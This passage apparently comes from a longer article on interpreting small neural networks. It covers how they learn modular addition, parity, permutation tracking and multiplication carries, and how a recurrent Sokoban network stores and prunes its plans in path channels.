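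The exponential growth comes partly from the choice of neuron. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that two neurons are enough for any k if they apply a sine instead of a power. Let S be the ordinary sum of the numbers. One neuron computes sin(2πS/p), and the other uses a shifted sine to compute cos(2πS/p). A weighted sum of the two gives cos(2π(S − c)/p), which is highest when c is the right answer. Huang and Li also proved that the width of a one-layer ReLU network must grow at least linearly with k if its input is only a count of how often each number occurs. This limit is weak for short lists, since modulo 47 it doesn't require even one neuron until there are more than 47 numbers to add.

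The difference also affected what the networks learned. When Huang and Li trained networks on lists of up to 19 numbers, those with sine neurons stayed almost perfectly accurate on much longer lists once they had enough training data, while ReLU networks fell to chance accuracy.

### Combining numbers in stages

A deeper network can avoid the exponential growth by adding two numbers at a time. To add 20, 30, 40 and 15 modulo 47, it can first calculate 20 + 30 = 3 and 40 + 15 = 8, then add 3 and 8 to get 11. A recurrent network can instead keep a running total of 3, then 43, then 11. Both methods work because how you group the numbers doesn't change their sum.

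Marchetti and colleagues build both kinds of network out of their network for two numbers, which needs 138 neurons modulo 47:

| Numbers to add | One hidden layer | Recurrent network | Adding in pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 138 neurons | 138 neurons, used once | 138 neurons in 1 layer |
| 3 | 368 neurons | 138 neurons, used twice | 276 neurons in 2 layers |
| 4 | 920 neurons | 138 neurons, used 3 times | 414 neurons in 2 layers |
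| 16 | 12,812,288 neurons | 138 neurons, used 15 times | 2,070 neurons in 4 layers |

(With three numbers, the third can wait for the second layer.)

The advantage of depth is even clearer when order matters, as it does with permutations. Two sine neurons can't replace the one-layer network in this case, because adding up the inputs loses their order. Marchetti and colleagues' general formula gives 2,640 neurons for combining four permutations of three items, more than the 1,296 entries in a lookup table of all possible inputs. That many neurons are enough, but a smaller network may exist. Still, a one-layer construction bigger than the lookup table is hardly a compact explanation. The recurrent construction stays the same size however many permutations there are.

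These constructions prove that efficient solutions exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Marchetti and colleagues have some evidence that it can. They trained recurrent networks on a group whose elements are pairs of remainders, with each remainder added separately. The networks learned one irreducible representation after another, much as other networks learn separate frequencies. Their recurrent weights also came to connect mainly neurons that used the same representation, as in the construction. Marchetti and colleagues say it would take much more evidence to show that training finds such solutions reliably.

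### A long program or one that is hard to find

ARC's difficulty with the ten-number network could mean that the network uses many rules that each handle some of the lists, and that no short program describes it. The network could also follow a short program that researchers haven't yet recognised. Its size doesn't show which is true, because a network that adds four numbers can have hundreds more neurons than one that adds two and still follow almost the same formula.

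Knowing that the task has a short solution does not help either, because the network may never have learned that solution. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn make this argument about the transformer in Casper's puzzle.

A short program that predicts the ten-number network's internal values, including on lists the network gets wrong, would establish the second possibility. A failed search is weaker evidence for the first, since Huang and colleagues' decompiler also failed on small transformers that had learned very simple languages. Researchers could measure how often their methods miss a program by testing them on networks known to contain one. Those networks would need connections as dense as those in ARC's trained network, or the test would be too easy.

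Researchers could also compare this network with five more in *AlgZoo* that have the same shape but were trained from different random seeds. A single formula that covered all of them after refitting a few numbers, as the angle formula does for many modular addition networks, would be good evidence of a short program. If each network needed its own long list of rules, the first possibility would look more likely. Researchers could also train networks on lists of four, five and six numbers and see how quickly the shortest accurate description grows. The leave-one-out maxima follow one pattern that extends to any length, so a description based on them should grow slowly.

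Both possibilities may be partly true. The network gets about one list in 21 wrong, but none of the second reader's simplified lists, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. The network's rule for the two largest numbers could be fairly short, even if it takes a long description to explain how the other numbers interfere with it. In that case, someone who wants to know how the network usually finds the answer might be satisfied long before ARC has its estimate of how often the network fails.

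## What happens when the algorithm has many steps

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, so it can't carry out an algorithm at one step per layer when the input requires more steps than it has layers. If it still gets the right answers, the program a person would write for the task may not describe what the transformer does.

### Parity without flipping a bit

The obvious program for computing parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) stores one bit and flips it at each 1. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a transformer can do the task in a single layer. Attention weights every symbol so far equally, which is enough to count the 1s, and the perceptron then converts the count to parity.

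| Symbol read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored bit, flipped at each 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Count of ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 if the count is odd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The stored bit at each step depends on the bit before it, but the transformer calculates all six counts at once. Liu and colleagues call this kind of network a *shortcut*. It produces the same states as an automaton, but its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps.

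The two methods fail differently. Flipping a bit works for any number of ones, but a ReLU perceptron has no short formula for "odd", so it has to learn the answer for each count more or less separately. Only about four in 100,000 random 100-bit strings contain 70 or more ones, so a network trained on such strings gets few examples with high counts.

Trained transformers make the mistakes this predicts. Their accuracy on parity fell when ones became more or less common than in training, and fell sharply on longer strings. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed perfect in both tests. Liu and colleagues treat counting as a likely explanation and don't claim to have reverse-engineered the networks. If they're right, an accurate description has to include which counts were common in training, which the one-line program omits.

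Shortcuts exist for every finite automaton. One general method merges neighbouring steps into pairs, then fours, then eights, so seven layers can cover 100 steps. Each value inside the network then records what a whole stretch of input would do to any starting state, rather than a state of the automaton. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. Tracking permutations of five items is one exception, unless a widely held conjecture about circuits is false.

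Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to imitate 19 automata on sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton. One automaton moves a piece left or right along a row with a wall at each end. Some attention heads in the trained network picked out the moments when the piece was at a wall. The piece's position depends only on its last contact with a wall and the moves since then, so the network doesn't need to replay the whole sequence of moves.

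### Two ways to track permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) asked which procedure language models learn for tracking the order of items as they are permuted. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five items, and the models had to give the resulting order after each permutation.

To tell the possible procedures apart, they used two sequences that differed only in the first permutation. They ran a model on one of them and, after a chosen layer, patched in activations from the other at the first few positions. They then looked at how many positions they had to patch to change the final answer. For eight permutations, two of the candidate procedures predict:

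| Procedure | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apply one permutation per layer | First 2 positions | First 3 | First 4 |
| Merge neighbouring stretches | First 2 positions | First 4 | All 8 |

The models fitted the merging pattern, and none seemed to apply the permutations one at a time. Some also used parity as a shortcut. Every permutation consists of either an odd or an even number of swaps, so a model can find the parity of the final order by counting the odd permutations, just as in the bit-string task. This rules out half of the possible orders, and the model then uses merging to choose among the rest.

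In the models that used parity, some early attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations, and a linear probe could read the parity from early layers. The other models had no such heads, and a probe could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all. The two groups also made different mistakes. As sequences grew longer than those in training, the parity models started getting the order wrong while still getting the parity right. The other models usually stayed accurate up to greater lengths.

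Sometimes only the order of the training data determined which procedure a model learned. Model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the procedures, while Pythia models tended to use the parity procedure if they started from random weights, but not if they had already learned to predict text. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity procedure.

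A short procedure with a fixed number of layers exists for three items, but the researchers found no sign of it in any model. They also caution that matching an algorithm's expected patching and probing results is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses that algorithm. They don't specify how the parity models merge the information that parity leaves out. This step differs between runs and seems brittle, perhaps because it relies on memorised cases.

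### Multiplication and its carries

Long multiplication requires a network to carry intermediate results from one column to the next. In 38 × 47, the ones column is 8 × 7 = 56, which gives the digit 6 and a carry of 5. The tens column is 3 × 7 + 8 × 4 + 5 = 58, which gives the digit 8 and another carry of 5. The hundreds column is 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, so the product is 1,786. Each digit depends on the products in its own column and, through the carry, on all the columns to its right.

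*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, because it never learned most of the middle digits. A 12-layer model did no better. The researchers then trained another two-layer network on examples that included the written working, and removed a little more of the working after each pass through the data. By the end, the network had to answer without any working, and it got every test problem right.

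In this network, each first-layer attention head reads a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores the result at an earlier position in the sequence. When the network is about to write an answer digit, second-layer heads read from the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For the third digit from the right, they read the three pairs in that column and pairs from the columns before it. A linear probe can also read the column's total, including the carry, much more accurately from this network than from the failed one.

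This explains how the network brings the right digits together, but it explains much less of the arithmetic. A head stores a weighted average of two digit representations, which identifies the pair but isn't their product. Bai and colleagues call their account partial. They tested one part of it by training a new network to predict the column totals along with the answer. It reached 99% accuracy without being given the working. So the failed network was probably missing those totals, though the new network may not use the same algorithm as the one they had analysed. The new network had similar attention patterns, plus a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

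Ordinary training can succeed if the digits are separated by spaces. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million problems without showing it any intermediate steps. With the spaces, the best of three runs got 89% of answers right, compared with 1% for a single run without them. The space before each answer digit seems to give the network somewhere to store the carry, which it represents as an angle on a ring.

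To test this, they replaced the activations at one of these spaces with those from a problem that had the same column sum but a different carry. For the fourth digit from the right, the answer changed as predicted in 46% of cases when the activations were replaced after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. For some digits further left, the carry first appeared at a neighbouring position and later moved to its own. Because the column sums matched, the test can't distinguish a stored carry from a stored column total.

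The network's remaining errors were almost always off by one. A slightly wrong angle would produce errors like these, but nothing in the schoolbook method predicts them.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that the difficulty of learning multiplication comes from the choice of network and layout, not from multiplication itself. If the products of all pairs of binary digits are arranged in a grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned this local rule from numbers of up to six bits, and repeating the rule gave the right answer on every pair of numbers tested, up to 4,096 bits. Transformers also learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. But the training data showed the correct grid after each step, so the network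 was learning one step of an algorithm that Wei had already chosen. The result shows that a very small network can represent the rule, but not that it would learn the rule from answers alone.

### Where a Sokoban network keeps its plan

Some networks also search by repeating a local rule. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that solves loop-free mazes by filling in dead ends until only the route remains. That work led to a study of Sokoban, a much harder game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

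The network has 1.29 million weights and learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in search procedure. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square of the board. The network solves a larger share of levels when given extra time before its first move, which suggests that it plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that an internal plan affects the network's moves, but couldn't rule out a set of multi-step heuristics. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes on the same kind of network and found what looked like a search from both ends.

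*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then found that people can read the plan directly from individual channels. If a "box right" channel has a high value at some square, a box on that square will go right. The paper calls such channels *path channels* and counts 59 among the network's 96: 20 track boxes, 10 track the player and 29 combine several directions.

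Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with short-term channels for moves within about ten steps and long-term channels for later ones. The earlier move blocks the later one from entering the short-term channels. Once the player makes the earlier move, the later one passes into them.

### How the network builds and prunes paths

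The network's layers are convolutional, so they apply the same small grids of weights, called *kernels*, at every square. Some kernels start a path at each box and each target. Others extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.

Take a corridor of seven squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. In simplified form, "box right" first becomes active at squares 1 and 6, then at 2 and 5, then at 3 and 4, where the two halves meet. Separate kernels handle turns. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight-line kernels, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

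Walls put negative values into the path channels. When a path hits a wall, the kernels that extend paths also spread these negative values back along it, which erases its last few steps. A weaker alternative can then take over. In one level, the path from the target went straight up, turned and ran into a wall. The negative values then travelled back to the earlier junction, and a path in the other direction grew until it met the one from the box.

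When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other through negative weights, and the stronger one wins. Only the short-term channels compete this way, so plans for later moves can survive.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these parts by intervening on the network:

| Intervention | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Erase what the 59 path channels remember from the previous step | Solve rate falls by 57.6% |
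| Do the same to 37 random path channels | Falls by 41.3% |
| Do the same to the 37 other channels | Falls by 10.5% |
| Edit the box channels to produce a different move | Works 86.3% of the time |
| Edit the player channels to produce a different move | Works 53.2% of the time |
| Make the negative values next to a fading path positive | Path survives in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones |
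| Delete the weights between two competing directions | Both paths stay active in a test level |

The player channels score low because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. The 48.9% is harder to interpret because negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between directions, and the test included those cases. The evidence for backtracking is therefore stronger in the long-term channels.

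### Comparison with textbook search

A textbook search program needs a way to represent positions, a model of what each move does, a rule for what to explore next and a way to compare plans. The Sokoban network has something like each of these. But it extends paths all over the board at once, while a typical program keeps a list of partial paths with their lengths and extends them one at a time. The network also uses the same activations to store a path and to measure how good that path is.

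This matters when the network chooses between paths. It favours whichever path connects first and most strongly. That is usually the shorter path, because it connects sooner, and training penalised every extra move, so "it searches for the shortest path" seems a reasonable summary. Taufeeque and colleagues found an exception when they gave the network two partly built paths, of 13 and 7 moves, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with a higher activation. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

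The account doesn't cover the whole network. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, or explain when the network switches from one box to another and why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. Four more networks with different random seeds developed similar path channels and kernels, so the main findings don't depend on a single training run. But all five networks share a design that favours local rules that work the same way everywhere on the board, so a transformer that learned Sokoban might need a very different description.

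### Deciding what to leave out

"It searches from both ends" describes the Sokoban network in a few words, but each further prediction requires more detail. The description has to include the relative strength of the kernels to predict that the network will sometimes take the longer path, and how quickly activations fade along a path to predict where it fails on large boards. The network fails on a zigzag level once the board is more than 15 squares wide. Multiplying its recurrent weights by 1.2 makes it work on boards up to 25 squares wide, but larger factors can make the plan chaotic. The description also needs a table of offsets to match the activations, because many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board.

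Taufeeque and colleagues also simplified their analysis by ignoring most of the effect of the *cell state*, a second store of memory in each layer. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each move lowers the network's performance by about 21%. Some of what the short description omits therefore helps the network solve Sokoban levels, whereas the leftovers in the network that adds modulo 113 mostly hurt its performance.

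The other cases involve similar choices. A description of a multiplication network can omit the ring if it only has to explain the correct answers, but it needs the ring to explain the errors. For the permutation models, "merges neighbouring stretches" describes both procedures but doesn't predict which models will still get the parity right on longer sequences.

In language models, even the general procedure may differ from task to task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models prepare for a word they will write later. Many of the circuits shared a pattern in which features for the planned word activate features that lead up to it. But the models didn't use one circuit for every planning task, and they learned common tasks sooner than rare ones. A description of how such a model plans would therefore also have to list the tasks on which it plans.

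Taufeeque and colleagues hope that work like theirs will help people find and correct the goals of AI systems that search internally. In the Sokoban network, looking at the path channels may be enough to tell which target a box is heading for. Predicting every plan the network might choose would also require explaining why moving the player by one square can change the plan, which nobody has done yet.
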